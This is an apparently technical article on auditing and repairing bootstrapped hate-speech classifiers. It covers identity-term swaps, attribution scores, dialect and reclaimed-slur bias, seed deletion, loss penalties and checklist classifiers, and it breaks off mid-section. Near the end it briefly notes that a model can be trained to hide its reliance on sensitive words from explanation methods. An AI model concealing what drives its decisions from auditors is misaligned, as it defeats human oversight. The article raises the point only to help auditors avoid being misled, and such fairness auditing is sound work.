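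The definition made Hy4 worse at detecting hate against immigrants, raising its excess misses from 2.9 to 6.7 points. The definition lists national and ethnic origin but not immigration status, and Hy4's output gave this omission as the reason. HateCheck counts immigrants as a protected group, so the definition is partly at fault. An auditor who labels data with a language model should check that the prompt names every group the classifier should protect.

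### Most false positive gaps shrank

For harmless texts, the differences between groups largely disappeared when the wording was the same. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of all harmless texts about Black people, compared with at most 3.6% for any other group. On the shared templates, the excess fell to 3.6 points. Most of the gap came from reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups. They accounted for 8 of GLM's 13 false positives about Black people.

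This result is weaker than the one for missed attacks because there are only 96 harmless templates. One more error moves a group's rate by a full point, and the interval for GLM's excess runs from 0.2 to 7.8 points. The result is also weak evidence about a bootstrapped BERT, which may be closer to the classifier that flagged four in five neutral statements. Controlling for wording explains where the gap came from, but GLM still flags harmless posts by Black people who use a reclaimed slur.

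If Hy4 labelled the training data for a weakly supervised classifier, it would mark many attacks on women as harmless. A confidence threshold probably wouldn't help, since Wang and Song found no systematic difference in the models' confidence between errors about women and errors about other groups.

### What the swaps and the stated reasons can establish

Swapping only the identity term can change more than the group a text mentions. "That woman" is a common way to refer to one person, while "that trans person" draws attention to the person's identity. DeepSeek and GLM labelled a threat to murder "that woman" as not hateful because it targeted an individual, and a careful reader might agree. But that reason can't explain the label for "Women are just so sickening", which is about women in general, and at least four of HateCheck's five annotators considered each of these texts hateful.

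Nine of the 32 attacks on women that Hy4 missed were misspelled texts. HateCheck's misspelled texts are variants of other texts in the set, and Hy4 tended to fail on both versions. The misses are therefore not fully independent, so the intervals are probably somewhat too narrow. Hy4's gap would still be clear with wider intervals, but GLM's might not be.

HateCheck texts are also short, averaging nine words, and their labels are deliberately clear. Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result shows only that a classifier lacks one particular weakness. Newer models may have been trained on HateCheck, which has been public since 2020. All four models in the 2026 test come from Chinese companies, so the results may not apply to other models.

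The stated reasons are weaker evidence than the labels. Once a model has labelled a text "not hateful", its reason has to justify that label, and denying that the text attacks a group is an obvious way to do so. Hy4's reasons for missed attacks on immigrants included such a denial or described the attack as personal 60% of the time, not far below the 73% for women. So the contrast partly reflects whether the model missed or caught the text, whatever the group. Wang and Song treat the reasons as the model's stated criteria and do not claim that they describe its internal process. In an audit, the reasons can suggest which edits to try next. If a reason describes an attack as personal, the auditor can change "women like you" to "all women" and see whether the label changes.

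### Which word scores reveal unfair predictions

Swapping identity terms requires a list of groups and suitable replacements. Attribution scores could help where there is no natural replacement, if they are high for the predictions that a swap would change. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues tested whether this is true of 16 variants of common scoring methods.

The researchers used comments that mention race (Black or white), gender (female or male) or religion (Christian, Muslim or Jewish) from two datasets, Civil Comments and Jigsaw. They excluded comments with slurs against these groups, since a slur can be a good reason to call a comment toxic. The classifiers were BERT, RoBERTa and three small language models. For each comment, they took the attribution score of the identity term, or the score with the largest absolute value if there were several terms. They then measured the correlation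 between these scores and individual unfairness, separately for each group and each predicted label.

Occlusion had the highest correlations for BERT, and the methods based on the L2 norm of the gradient had the highest for the language model Qwen3-4B. Averaging the components of the gradient did much worse than taking the norm, as it did when Bastings and colleagues planted shortcuts in BERT.

Occlusion succeeds partly because removing an identity term is much like replacing it, so a low correlation would have been surprising. The gradient norm result is more informative because it involves no edit. When Wang and colleagues split Qwen3-4B's predictions on race-related comments in half by gradient norm, average individual unfairness was 5.02 points in the upper half and 0.09 in the lower half.

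Asking a language model about its own bias worked far less well than the gradient norm. Qwen3-4B flagged 86 of its 4,000 answers as influenced by stereotypes, and those answers were less unfair on average than the rest. It was also prompted to list the five words that most influenced each answer. Answers for which it listed an identity term averaged 3.55 points of unfairness, compared with 1.49 for the others. The lists were therefore of some use, but their weakness compared with the gradient norm is another reason not to rely on a model's stated reasons.

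Swapping identity terms is still the more direct test for an auditor who has a list of groups. The gradient norm is most useful for choosing which of a million posts to edit first, or for terms such as hashtags that have no obvious counterpart. An auditor can't infer gaps between groups from high scores, and the scores were not a reliable way to pick the fairest of several classifiers. Reducing individual unfairness may not reduce the gaps between groups. When the team trained BERT on copies of the comments with the race swapped, individual unfairness fell from 3.2 to 0.5 points, but the disparity in false positive rates rose from 0.5 to 5.9.

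### Dialect

Some cues reveal who is writing rather than whom the post is about. The best-studied example is African-American English. Sabadin and colleagues review earlier work in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in this dialect offensive. Human labeling is part of the cause, because annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when researchers told them its likely dialect.

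The problem persists in widely used models. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that the open model toxic-bert on average scored African-American English 1.8 times as high as standard American English for toxicity and 8.8 times as high for "identity hate". Ratios like these don't show how many posts a platform would remove. An average score that rises from 0.005 to 0.044 is 8.8 times as high, but few posts may reach a removal threshold of 0.5.

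Seed lists can add to this bias. If a list includes a word that speakers of the dialect use among friends, the rule labels many of their friendly posts as hateful. Those posts also share the dialect's spellings and grammar, so the classifier can learn the dialect itself as an indicator of hate. Deleting the seed from the training texts would not remove the link between the dialect and the hateful label.

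A ranked list of words can't show dialect directly, so a better test is to have speakers of a dialect write the same harmless message in that dialect and in standard English, then compare the scores. A language model could write the pairs more cheaply, but it may change the tone as well as the dialect.

### Reclaimed slurs

Members of a group sometimes use a slur against their own group with pride or affection. HateCheck has 81 texts that do this, and all four of the older classifiers wrongly flagged most of them. Accuracy varied widely between slurs. On the 19 texts with a reclaimed form of the n-word, BERT trained on Davidson's tweets was right 89.5% of the time, while BERT trained on Founta's tweets got every one wrong. The training data must explain most of that difference, because the two models have the same design. The exact figures matter less than the contrast because there are so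 few texts.

HateCheck's annotators agreed almost perfectly on its texts overall, but real posts are much less clear. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked 21 people to judge posts containing a slur that their own community has reclaimed. The study used 100 posts for each of three slurs: the n-word, the homophobic f-word and the b-word. For each post, participants decided whether they would want a moderation system to report it as hate speech, first assuming that the author belonged to the group and then assuming that the author did not.

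Annotators from the affected community disagreed widely. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement on reporting ranged from 0.17 to 0.20 for authors inside the group and from −0.06 to 0.25 for authors outside it. In interviews, participants connected their views to their own experiences with the word. So hiring annotators from the community is sensible, but it doesn't produce a single correct answer.

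Chance and colleagues also compared the share of participants who wanted each post reported with Perspective's score for attacks on identity. For the n-word, the average difference was 0.42 if the author was Black and 0.14 if not. Perspective therefore scored these posts roughly as participants judged them when the author was not Black. It gave every post with the n-word a score of at least 0.40. The author's assumed identity mattered much less for the b-word, which is now common in mainstream culture. The average difference was 0.18 for in-group authors and 0.22 for out-group authors.

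One of the largest errors was on a post about smoking 20 "f\*gs" at once, where the word is British English for cigarettes. A better classifier could correct this error from the text alone, but not errors where the right decision depends on who wrote the post, because most classifiers don't receive that information.

The study is small, and its participants came from networks for people who work in AI, such as Black in AI and Queer in AI, so it can't show how common each view is in these communities. But views differed even within this fairly uniform sample, which makes a single label for each post questionable.

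### A test set for a bootstrapped classifier

HateCheck is a good starting point, but its seven groups and fixed wording can't cover the words that a particular loop has learned. An auditor needs a test set made for the classifier in question, with four parts:

| Part | Texts | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless posts for each identity term | Random real posts that people have labelled harmless, with swapped copies and a neutral copy | False positive gap and individual unfairness |
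| Attacks without slurs | Hateful posts with no seed, slur or profanity, in the same wording for each group | Share of attacks missed for each group |
| Words the loop added | Harmless posts containing words that became indicators in later rounds | False positive rate for each word and round |
| Speech within groups | Dialect pairs and reclaimed slurs | Change in score, and fit with the range of annotators' views |

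The attacks without slurs need particular care because the seed rule can't find them. They should cover groups for which the seed list had no slur, because the classifier is most likely to fail on those groups. Silcock and Löwe's loop failed in this way on religious groups missing from its starting set.

Small test sets produce gaps in error rates by chance. Sabadin and colleagues simulated ten language communities with the same true error rate of 10%. The best and worst communities differed by an average of 9.2 percentage points with 100 texts each, and by 4.6 points with 400. They estimate that detecting one community whose error rate is 10 points worse requires about 200 texts per community for each type of error, and that detecting a 5-point difference requires about 800. For seven groups, detecting a 10-point difference would therefore require about 1,400 harmless posts and 1,400 hateful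 ones. Copies of the same post with swapped identity terms don't count as separate posts in these totals, although comparing the copies directly can reveal smaller effects.

Collecting 200 harmless posts for every word that a loop adds is too much. The election system accepted 306 words, which would require 61,200 posts. It takes less work to start with 20 posts per word and collect more only for words where the classifier flags several of them. Comparing the verdict on each flagged post with the verdict on a neutral copy then shows whether the word caused the flag.

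None of these posts should be in the unlabelled pool, or the loop could label them and train on them. The auditor should also save the classifier after every round and run each version on the same test set. Suppose the false positive rate for harmless posts about a small religious community is 6% after round 1, 8% after round 2 and 31% after round 3, while the rate for posts about local sports clubs stays at 5%. The auditor should then start with the posts mentioning the community that were newly labelled in round 2, because the round 3 classifier was the first to train on them.

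## Repairing the classifier and auditing it again

An auditor who finds a bad indicator can change the labelling rules, the training texts or the model. Auditors usually change the rules first, because a faulty rule produces the same wrong labels every time the loop runs.

### Dropping and narrowing seeds

Reading a random sample of about 100 matches for each seed shows roughly what share is hateful. Some seeds should be removed outright, such as "islamist" in the 2016 election system.

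A seed word with a second meaning can often stay if its rule is narrowed. Dong, Wang and Shang (2023), in *Debiasing Made State-of-the-art*, give two examples from newsgroup posts sorted by topic. The seed "windows" labelled a post about cars as "computer" because its author liked power windows, and "circuit" labelled a post about an abortion protest as "science" because it mentioned a circuit judge. A rule that skips "power windows" and "circuit judge" would avoid both errors.

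Suppose a rule searches for a slur that is also part of several place names, and it matches 2,000 posts, of which 1,100 are hateful. Excluding the place names removes 700 matches, including 35 hateful ones. The share of correct labels rises from 55% to 82%, and the rule loses only 3% of the hateful posts it used to find.

Learned terms need the same check before each new round. If some posts have already been labelled because of a rejected word, they have to be removed from the training set, along with any posts the classifier labelled after learning from them. The labelling record makes this possible, but restarting the loop from the corrected list is simpler.

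Better rules do not remove the association between a slur and the group it targets. In the six invented posts, "Muslim" occurred in every post labelled hateful, and would have done so even if the rule had made no mistakes. The best remedy is probably to add posts that name the group and have been labelled harmless by people. Adding three such posts to the six lowers the ratio for "Muslim" from 4 to 1.6 and raises the ratio for the slur from 4 to 6.4.

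### Label bias

Wrong labels harm a classifier more when they follow a pattern. A seed rule creates such a pattern, called label bias, because every text it mislabels contains a seed.

Dong and colleagues demonstrated this with a control experiment. They made a second set of labels for texts that had been labelled by seeds, starting from the true labels and flipping some at random. The two sets had the same share of wrong labels, overall and for each class, and confused the same classes equally often. BERT's confidence was a good guide to which labels were correct when the model was trained on the randomly flipped set, but a much poorer one when it was trained on the seed labels.

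A classifier can't predict random labeling errors from the text, so it mostly learns the pattern in the correct labels. But errors caused by seed words are easy to predict, so a classifier that has learned that "windows" means computers will also be confident when it mislabels a post about car windows. This makes the confidence threshold in bootstrapping less reliable.

### Seed deletion and random deletion

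The first repair that Dong and colleagues propose is to delete the seeds from the training texts:

1. The seed rule labels the texts as usual.
2. A program deletes from each text the seeds for its assigned label.
3. A classifier trains on the shortened texts.
4. Its confidence decides which half of the labels to keep.
5. A new classifier trains on the texts with those labels and then labels more texts over five rounds.

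Without "windows", the classifier in step 3 has to classify the car post by words such as "seats" and "cruise control", so it should be less confident that the post is about computers.

The second repair is for cases where nobody has the seed list any more. The program deletes a fixed share p of the words in every text, chosen at random. This succeeds if all the seeds disappear and at least one informative word remains. For a text with s seeds and c informative words,

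chance of success = p^s × (1 − p^c),

which is highest when

p = (s ÷ (s + c))^(1 ÷ c).

The seed-labelled texts in AG News, a collection of short news items, have a median of 27 informative words, counting all words except very common ones such as "the". With one seed, the best deletion ratio is (1 ÷ 28)^(1 ÷ 27), or about 0.88, which gives a chance of success of 0.88 × (1 − 1 ÷ 28), or about 0.85.

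Social media posts are often shorter. With one seed and eight informative words, the best ratio is 0.76 and the chance of success is 0.68. The seed remains in 24% of such posts, and in another 8% it is deleted along with every informative word. If the post contains the slur twice, the chance of success at the same ratio drops to 0.51.

These are the F1 scores on topic classification, in percent and calculated over all texts together. The last column shows the result when the team used the true labels to discard every wrong seed label:

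| Dataset | Seed deletion | Random deletion | Correct labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, 4 topics | 84.3 | 86.2 | 86.3 |
| 20 Newsgroups, 5 topics | 86.4 | 84.4 | 90.6 |
| New York Times, 5 topics | 92.4 | 91.7 | 97.0 |
| 20 Newsgroups, 17 topics | 73.7 | 76.3 | 81.1 |
| New York Times, 26 topics | 81.7 | 84.6 | 96.5 |

Training on all the seed labels scores about 80 on 20 Newsgroups with five topics, so either kind of deletion is a clear improvement. The same study's film reviews, which test sentiment, are a harder case. Seeds matched only 990 of the 10,662 reviews, and 28% of the resulting labels were wrong. Even with only the correct labels, the classifier scored 79.6.

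Dong and colleagues tested whether random deletion helps only by making the training texts more varied. They deleted random words but always kept the seeds. Performance was much worse than with ordinary random deletion, although the texts differed by only a word or two, so removing the seeds itself helps.

Random deletion brought no significant improvement when the labels came from X-Class, a system that compares the meaning of a text with the names of the classes. It may therefore help little when a language model writes the labels, since no single word determines the label.

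### Why deletion is riskier for hate speech

Dong and colleagues did not test either method on hate speech, where a seed is often real evidence. A slur can be the main reason a post is hateful, whereas "Windows" is only weak evidence that a post is about computers. A classifier trained without slurs may miss them unless it learned them in pretraining.

Deletion also doesn't stop the classifier from treating group names as signs of hate. With the slur deleted from the six invented posts, "Muslim" still has a ratio of 4 and is by far the strongest indicator. The classifier would confidently keep the wrong label on the post reporting that a Muslim neighbour was called a slur. Random deletion removes the group name as often as the slur, but wherever the name remains, it still occurs with the hateful label.

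Deleting the seeds is therefore safer for choosing labels than for training the final classifier. Dong and colleagues describe deletion only for the classifier that chooses labels, so the final classifier can still learn from the seeds. For hate speech, the classifier that chooses labels also needs harmless posts about the targeted groups, or it will choose them by group name.

### Balancing the training texts

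If "Muslim" occurs too often in texts labelled hateful, giving more weight to the harmless texts that contain it seems an obvious repair. In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) did this for thousands of words at once, weighting the training texts so that each word would appear equally often with every label. Their tasks were to judge how the meanings of two texts relate and whether two questions are duplicates. No single word should predict the answer in either task.

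The weighting worked on three of four datasets. For duplicate questions, the average imbalance per word fell from 15.4 to 4.7 percentage points. Serrano and colleagues then trained RoBERTa on the weighted data and compared its accuracy on test texts whose labels fit the original word associations with its accuracy on those whose labels contradict them. On two of the three datasets, RoBERTa was still more accurate on the texts whose labels fit, with p-values of at most 0.000012. On the third, the evidence of bias disappeared. The p-values don't measure how large the remaining bias was.

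One likely reason is that balancing single words made pairs of words less balanced. For 200 random pairs, the average imbalance rose on all three datasets, and on one it went from 5.9 to 12.2 points. In hate speech data, "Muslim" could be balanced overall while "these Muslims" became more strongly tied to hate. Another possible reason is that a few heavily weighted harmless posts are less varied than many ordinary ones, so the classifier learns less from them.

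Balancing isn't useless, since UNMASK's successful repair used a form of it. But balanced word counts don't show that a classifier is repaired.

### Filtering and relabelling

Filtering discards texts that a classifier could label correctly by using a shortcut. Zhou, Sap and colleagues tested it in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) on 86,000 tweets from Founta's collection, which was built by bootstrapping. They counted both hateful and abusive tweets as toxic. One filter kept only the third of the tweets that were hardest for RoBERTa to learn, on the theory that a classifier can label the easy ones by using shortcuts. For comparison, they also trained on the easiest third and on a random third.

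| Training tweets | Correlation of swear words with "toxic" | False positive rate, tweets with swear words | Correlation of identity terms with "toxic" | False positive rate, tweets with identity terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.67 | 64.7% | 0.04 | 10.2% |
| Random third | 0.67 | 67.2% | 0.03 | 9.3% |
| Hardest third | 0.58 | 62.0% | 0.01 | 6.3% |
| Easiest third | 0.77 | 60.3% | 0.08 | 5.9% |

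Keeping the hardest tweets weakened the associations in the data, and false positives on identity terms fell by about four points. But the easiest tweets had the strongest associations, and the classifier trained on them produced the fewest false positives, partly because it was worse at finding toxic tweets. A word's association in the filtered data is therefore a poor predictor of how the trained classifier will treat it.

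Zhou and colleagues also trained RoBERTa alongside a simple model whose only input was the swear words. The simple model was meant to learn the link between swear words and the label so that RoBERTa would not, and the team discarded it after training. False positives on tweets with swear words fell to 43.7%, but overall accuracy fell from 94.2% to 89.7% and false positives on identity terms rose to 14.0%.

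Repairs of this kind might do worse on data collected with seeds. On Davidson's tweets, which came from a search for about 1,000 terms, a similar repair raised the false positive rate from 25.0% to 28.6% for identity terms and from 63.6% to 72.7% for swear words. These percentages fit a change of only one tweet in each group (from 7 to 8 out of 28, and from 7 to 8 out of 11), so they are very weak evidence.

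Correcting the labels reduced dialect bias more than filtering the training data did. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-3 rewrite toxic-labelled tweets from African-American English into white-aligned English. If a classifier classified the rewrite as harmless, they relabelled the original as harmless, which changed 954 of 8,260 labels. The false positive rate on tweets in African-American English fell from 16.8% to 12.7%, compared with 13.7% when training on only the hardest third of the data.

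The difference was clearer on tweets by people who had reported their race. The original classifier flagged 12.6% of tweets by African-American authors and 7.2% of tweets by white authors, a gap of 5.4 points. Relabelling reduced the gap to 3.7 points, while training on the hardest third left it at 5.3. The researchers agreed with 84% of the new labels in a sample of 50 and warn against using GPT-3 this way in practice. Speakers of the dialect would be better judges, and a team could ask them to start with the tweets whose classification changes after rewriting.

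### Deleting identity words or penalising their scores

The simplest way to change how a model treats identity words is to remove them from its input. Kennedy and colleagues deleted their 25 identity words from all training and test posts. This prevents the classifier from reacting to "Muslims", but it also turns "I hate Muslims" into "I hate".

Their alternative keeps the words and adds a penalty during training:

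total loss = classification loss + α × sum over identity words of (SOC score)².

Training minimizes the total loss, which pushes the SOC scores of these words toward zero. The weight α sets the strength of the penalty. Because SOC averages over many neighbouring words, the penalty mainly reduces the effect that "Muslims" has regardless of context. The classifier can still learn that the word matters after "I hate".

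The team measured false positives on 12,500 New York Times articles containing the identity words, assuming that none were hateful. The first two columns below are averages over ten training runs. The last two are approximate counts calculated from the average precision and recall on the Gab test posts.

| BERT classifier | Accuracy on news articles | F1 on Gab posts | Hateful posts found, of 372 | Harmless posts flagged, of 1,214 |
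|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired | 77.8% | 67.9 | 249 | 107 |
| Identity words deleted | 89.8% | 63.4 | 223 | 107 |
| Weak penalty (α = 0.1) | 83.2% | 69.5 | 257 | 109 |
| Strong penalty (α = 1) | 90.1% | 66.7 | 258 | 143 |

Deletion more than halves the errors on news articles, but the classifier misses about 25 more hateful posts, presumably because it can no longer detect whom they attack. The strong penalty does as well on the articles without missing those additional posts, so it is the better choice.

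With the strong penalty, the classifier flags about 36 more harmless posts on Gab, a drawback that doesn't show up in the results on news articles. It may have become more sensitive to angry language in general once it could rely less on group names. The weak penalty avoids this increase but removes only about a quarter of the errors on the articles. Its slightly higher F1 could be due to chance, given how much the unrepaired classifier varied between runs.

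The right strength therefore depends on how the classifier will be used. A platform that deletes flagged posts should choose α using harmless posts from its own users, because a setting chosen on news articles could increase wrongful deletions.

The second dataset, sentences from the white-supremacist forum Stormfront, left less room for improvement because the unrepaired classifier already got 92.3% of the articles right. The strong penalty raised this to 95.4% and deletion to only 92.5%. F1 changed by less than a point in both cases.

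After the penalty, "muslim" fell 1,855 places in the ranking of BERT's indicators on Gab. This is weak evidence of a repair, because the penalty acts directly on the scores used for the ranking. The drops of 260 places for "mosques" and 635 for "muhammad" are more encouraging, because the penalty did not target those words.

Some of the words that replaced them look like sound indicators, such as "traitor", "poisoned" and "infection", which fit insults and dehumanising language. Others look less sound, such as "alive", "ought" and "stayed", which rose 5,606 places into the top 20. These may be new accidental cues, or rare words with unreliable averages. Two slurs for Jewish people also dropped out of the top 20, so an auditor should check whether a repaired classifier still catches attacks that contain them.

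The penalty is affordable. One pass through the Gab training data took about 20 minutes with it and 5 minutes without.

### Penalties and fairness between groups

Wang and colleagues also used many of their scoring methods as penalties. These penalties reduced the differences in missed toxic comments between racial, gender and religious groups, usually with little loss of accuracy. They also reduced individual unfairness for race. Penalising attention weights worked well for BERT.

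Changing the training data gave less consistent results. Balancing the groups in the data lowered BERT's individual unfairness for gender from 0.66 to 0.42 points, but raised it for race from 3.17 to 3.79 and for religion from 1.27 to 2.01.

Wang and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty separately for each fairness measure, by balancing that measure against accuracy on held-out comments. The reductions in the gap in missed toxic comments and in individual unfairness may therefore come from two different classifiers, and a platform can deploy only one. They also cite earlier research in which reducing a model's reliance on sensitive features sometimes made both accuracy and fairness worse. They think their results differ because the earlier team tuned its penalties for accuracy alone. If so, how much a penalty helps depends on the fairness measure used to tune it.

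### Classifiers built on explicit criteria

A more drastic repair is to replace the classifier with one that uses criteria chosen by people. *xList-Hate* has a language model answer ten yes-or-no questions about each text. The questions include whether the text targets a protected group, contains a slur, dehumanises anyone or threatens harm, and whether the writer endorses the message or is only quoting it. The model answers each question separately and is never asked whether the text is hate speech. A small decision tree, trained on labelled texts, uses the ten answers to decide that.

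This design suits the post about the insulted neighbour. The model could answer that the post contains a slur and that the writer does not endorse it, and the tree could combine the two answers. If the verdict is wrong, an auditor can see which answer caused it.

The checklist does worse than ordinary training on texts like those in the training data, but it holds up better on other datasets. These are AUC scores for the checklist with the language model Mistral 24B, for the same model trained directly on the labels, and for BERT:

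| Training data | Classifier | Same dataset | Average on four other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | Checklist | 0.842 | 0.897 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | Mistral, trained directly | 0.912 | 0.910 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | BERT | 0.869 | 0.742 |
| HateXplain | Checklist | 0.830 | 0.901 |
| HateXplain | Mistral, trained directly | 0.924 | 0.658 |
| HateXplain | BERT | 0.866 | 0.688 |

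The score of 0.658 is unusually low. The other language models trained directly on HateXplain averaged between 0.79 and 0.88 on the other datasets. The advantage over BERT is large, but much of it could come from using a far bigger model. The checklist is also slow, at 1.24 seconds per text, so a million posts would take about two weeks on the single graphics card used in the study.

A concept bottleneck is a similar design with more, and vaguer, criteria. In *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models*, Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues (2025) ask a language model whether each adjective on a long list, such as "derogatory" or "prejudiced", describes a text. The probability of a "yes" is the adjective's score, and a small network classifies the text from these scores alone.

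Across five datasets covering offensive language, trolling, hate speech and replies to it, the average F1 was 0.685, compared with 0.713 for the best fine-tuned model. Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues point out that reducing a text to adjectives inevitably loses information. The average drops to 0.655 when the older Llama 2 is used instead of Llama 3.1.

Both designs make the last step of the decision easy to inspect, but the language model's answers can still depend on bad cues. It might call a post "derogatory" because the post mentions Muslims. A model that treats attacks on women as personal, as Hy4 did, could answer that such an attack targets no protected group.

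The published checklist examples already include some loose answers. Mistral labelled one comment as containing slurs or epithets, citing the word "lunatics". The question about protected groups had little influence in the learned trees, and the paper suggests that it is redundant because dehumanising language already implies a target. This may be true in those datasets, but when that question has little influence, a loose answer about slurs could lead the classifier to label a general insult as hate speech.

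Neither design has therefore been shown to repair identity-term bias. An auditor could test for this bias directly by swapping group names in harmless posts and recording which answers change. If the answer about slurs changed, for example, that would be an error, and the auditor would know which prompt to fix.

### Auditing the repaired classifier

A penalty on explanations can hide a classifier's reliance on a word without removing it. With SOC, for example, a classifier can lower a word's score by changing how it scores the text with the word blanked out. Here are invented scores, in log-odds, for one harmless post:

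| Version of the post | Before the penalty | Reliance removed | Reliance hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muslim families shop here | 1.9 | −1.3 | 1.9 |
| [blank] families shop here | −1.4 | −1.4 | 1.8 |
| Local families shop here | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

In both repaired versions, the first two rows differ by only 0.1, so the penalty treats the versions alike. But the classifier in the last column still flags the post because of the word "Muslim", as replacing it with "Local" shows. The classifiers that Kennedy and colleagues trained made fewer errors on real news articles, so the penalty must have removed some of their reliance on such words rather than hiding all of it.

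Wang and colleagues tested which scoring methods still work on BERT classifiers trained with penalties to reduce individual unfairness on race. They checked whether high scores for identity terms still coincided with predictions that change when the group changes.

| Scoring method | Ability to detect unfair predictions after a penalty |
|---|---|
| Occlusion | Little changed, sometimes better |
| L2 norm of the gradient, or of gradient times input | Little changed, sometimes better |
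| DeepLift, which compares a text with a neutral reference input | Little changed, sometimes better |
| Integrated gradients | Weaker when the penalty also used gradients |
| Attention | Much weaker, especially when the penalty also used attention |

An auditor should therefore not judge a repair with attention, integrated gradients, or the method that supplied the penalty. Occlusion and the gradient norm are better choices.

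Wang and colleagues discuss earlier work that was more pessimistic about explanations of repaired models, and suggest that it looked only at the size of the scores. After a penalty, all the scores for identity terms may be small, but the largest can still mark the unfair predictions. It makes more sense to rank posts by these scores within the repaired classifier, and edit the highest-ranked ones, than to compare average scores before and after the repair.

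This evidence covers one type of model and one kind of bias, and the penalties were honest attempts to reduce that bias. Other research that Wang and colleagues cite shows that developers can deliberately train a model to give sensitive words low scores even though it still uses them. An outside auditor with reason to distrust the developer should rely mainly on edited posts and keep those posts private.

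The second audit needs fresh test posts. If the team used the first set to choose α or to decide which seeds to drop, good results on that set may not carry over to other posts. The new set should include words related to the repaired ones, such as "hijab" if the penalty covered "Muslim", since the classifier may now rely on them instead. It should also include attacks without slurs, to check whether the repair made the classifier miss more hate.

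One retrained classifier is not enough for a fair comparison. Accuracy on the news articles had a standard deviation of about five points across runs, both with and without the weak penalty. If the results are roughly normally distributed, a single run with the penalty would do worse than a single run without it about 22% of the time, even though the penalty helps on average. Five or ten runs of each version would show the penalty's effect much more clearly.

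In a bootstrapped system, applying the penalty only to the final classifier leaves the earlier pseudo-labels unchanged, so a new classifier trained on them without the penalty can learn the same group names again. The team should either apply the penalty in every round or use the repaired classifier to relabel the whole pool.

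## How far an audit should change trust in the classifier

The purpose of an audit is to decide what to use the classifier for, and a bad result should affect that decision more than a good one. If the classifier flags harmless posts that contain "Muslim" but clears them when "local" replaces the word, it has a fault and should not remove posts without human review. The classifier may still have this fault even if the audit finds no bad indicators.

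### Why a clean result is weaker evidence

Editing a few dozen posts can establish that the classifier depends on a particular cue. A word list with no suspect cues is much weaker evidence that no such dependence exists, because the scoring method may have missed the cue, the reader may not have recognised it, the cue may not be a word, or the audited posts may not have contained it.

In a hypothetical set of 200 classifiers, 100 are faulty because they depend on a group name. Audits find this fault in 60 of them and wrongly report it in 5 of the 100 sound classifiers. A bad result then raises the probability that a classifier is faulty from 50% to 92% (60 of 65), while a clean result lowers it only to 30% (40 of 135).

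The 60% detection rate may be too high, since people often miss cues they were not told about. Some participants in the user study by Adebayo and colleagues saw the training images that had most influenced a prediction, but this did not lead them to reject faulty models either. An auditor can roughly estimate their own method's detection rate by planting a word in a copy of the classifier.

### Choosing between several classifiers

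A team with several repaired versions of a classifier might compare their attribution scores for identity terms to pick the fairest. Wang and colleagues tested this method on seven versions of each BERT-type classifier and four prompts for each language model. They ranked the candidates by the average size of the identity-term scores on up to 500 validation comments, then checked whether this ranking matched the candidates' individual unfairness on separate test comments.

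Some methods ranked the candidates well in certain cases, such as the gradient norm for race and religion in BERT, but none did so consistently. Measuring individual unfairness directly on the validation comments worked better, and for the language models it ranked the candidates perfectly. The comparison favours the direct measure because it is the quantity the team wanted to predict, and a perfect ranking of four candidates happens by chance one time in 24. Still, swapping the group names often takes less compute than calculating the scores, so there is little reason to choose a model by its scores.

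Wang and colleagues suggest that repairs change the scores, so that averages from different models are not comparable.

Neither approach predicted which candidate would have the smallest gaps in error rates between groups, even when the team measured those gaps on the validation comments. The small sample may be part of the reason, because dividing 500 comments by group and label leaves few for estimating each error rate.

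### Language models as judges of bias

Asking a language model to spot biased predictions is easier than computing scores or editing posts, but less reliable. In the same study, Qwen3-4B flagged 86 of 4,000 predictions, and these had an average individual unfairness of 0.065 points, compared with 2.59 for the rest. All 86 were comments it had called toxic.

A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, did better on the same predictions. The 399 it flagged had an average unfairness of 4.42 points, compared with 2.35 for the others. They made up 10% of the predictions and contained about 17% of the total unfairness, which is only a little better than a random selection. The half of the predictions with the highest gradient norms contained about 98%. The study did not test the stronger judges that now exist, but an auditor should check any judge against swapped group names before relying on it.

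### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Wang and colleagues also tested their scores with human auditors. Six annotators saw which words had contributed to predictions on 48 comments about race, and rated how much each prediction seemed to rely on racial bias. The middle column below gives the correlation between the annotators' ratings and the measured individual unfairness.

| Scoring method | Correlation with unfairness | How easy to interpret (1–5) |
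|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, direction hidden | 0.43 | 2.9 |
| Attention | 0.40 | 2.3 |
| Occlusion | 0.34 | 2.8 |
| SHAP | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Gradient times input, L2 norm | 0.12 | 3.2 |
| Gradient times input, mean | −0.08 | 2.4 |

The method that annotators found easiest to interpret was of little use to them. With so few comments, the order of the top three methods could easily be chance. All 48 predictions were correct, and nobody rated them without an explanation, so we can't tell from the study whether explanations help people catch errors.

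Explanations seem to make professional moderators faster but not more accurate. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) had 25 Snapchat moderators judge 2,400 posts each. Highlighting the target and the abusive phrase saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4%, while a general statement of the rule saved no time. Accuracy did not change significantly, even on the 10% of posts that the team deliberately paired with wrong explanations. The explanations came from human annotations, and the best model available at the time produced much worse ones.

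Untrained people are easier to mislead. Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, had GPT-3 argue that tweets were hateful or that they were not, regardless of whether they were. On a scale from 1 to 5, a short argument that a tweet was hateful raised the average hatefulness rating of harmless tweets from 3.16 to 3.64, and a short argument that it was not lowered the average to 2.73. When people saw both arguments, the average was 3.14, almost the same as when they saw neither. The paper reports that explanations led people to misclassify about 20% of the tweets. That figure is less reliable than the averages because it compares the majority votes of two different groups of three people, which would have differed on some tweets even without explanations.

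Presenting both sides also helped in a more recent experiment. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked people in Germany to report illegal posts, including hate speech, and choose the law each post broke. One group of 150 saw a single suggestion with a reason, and another saw arguments for and against several laws.

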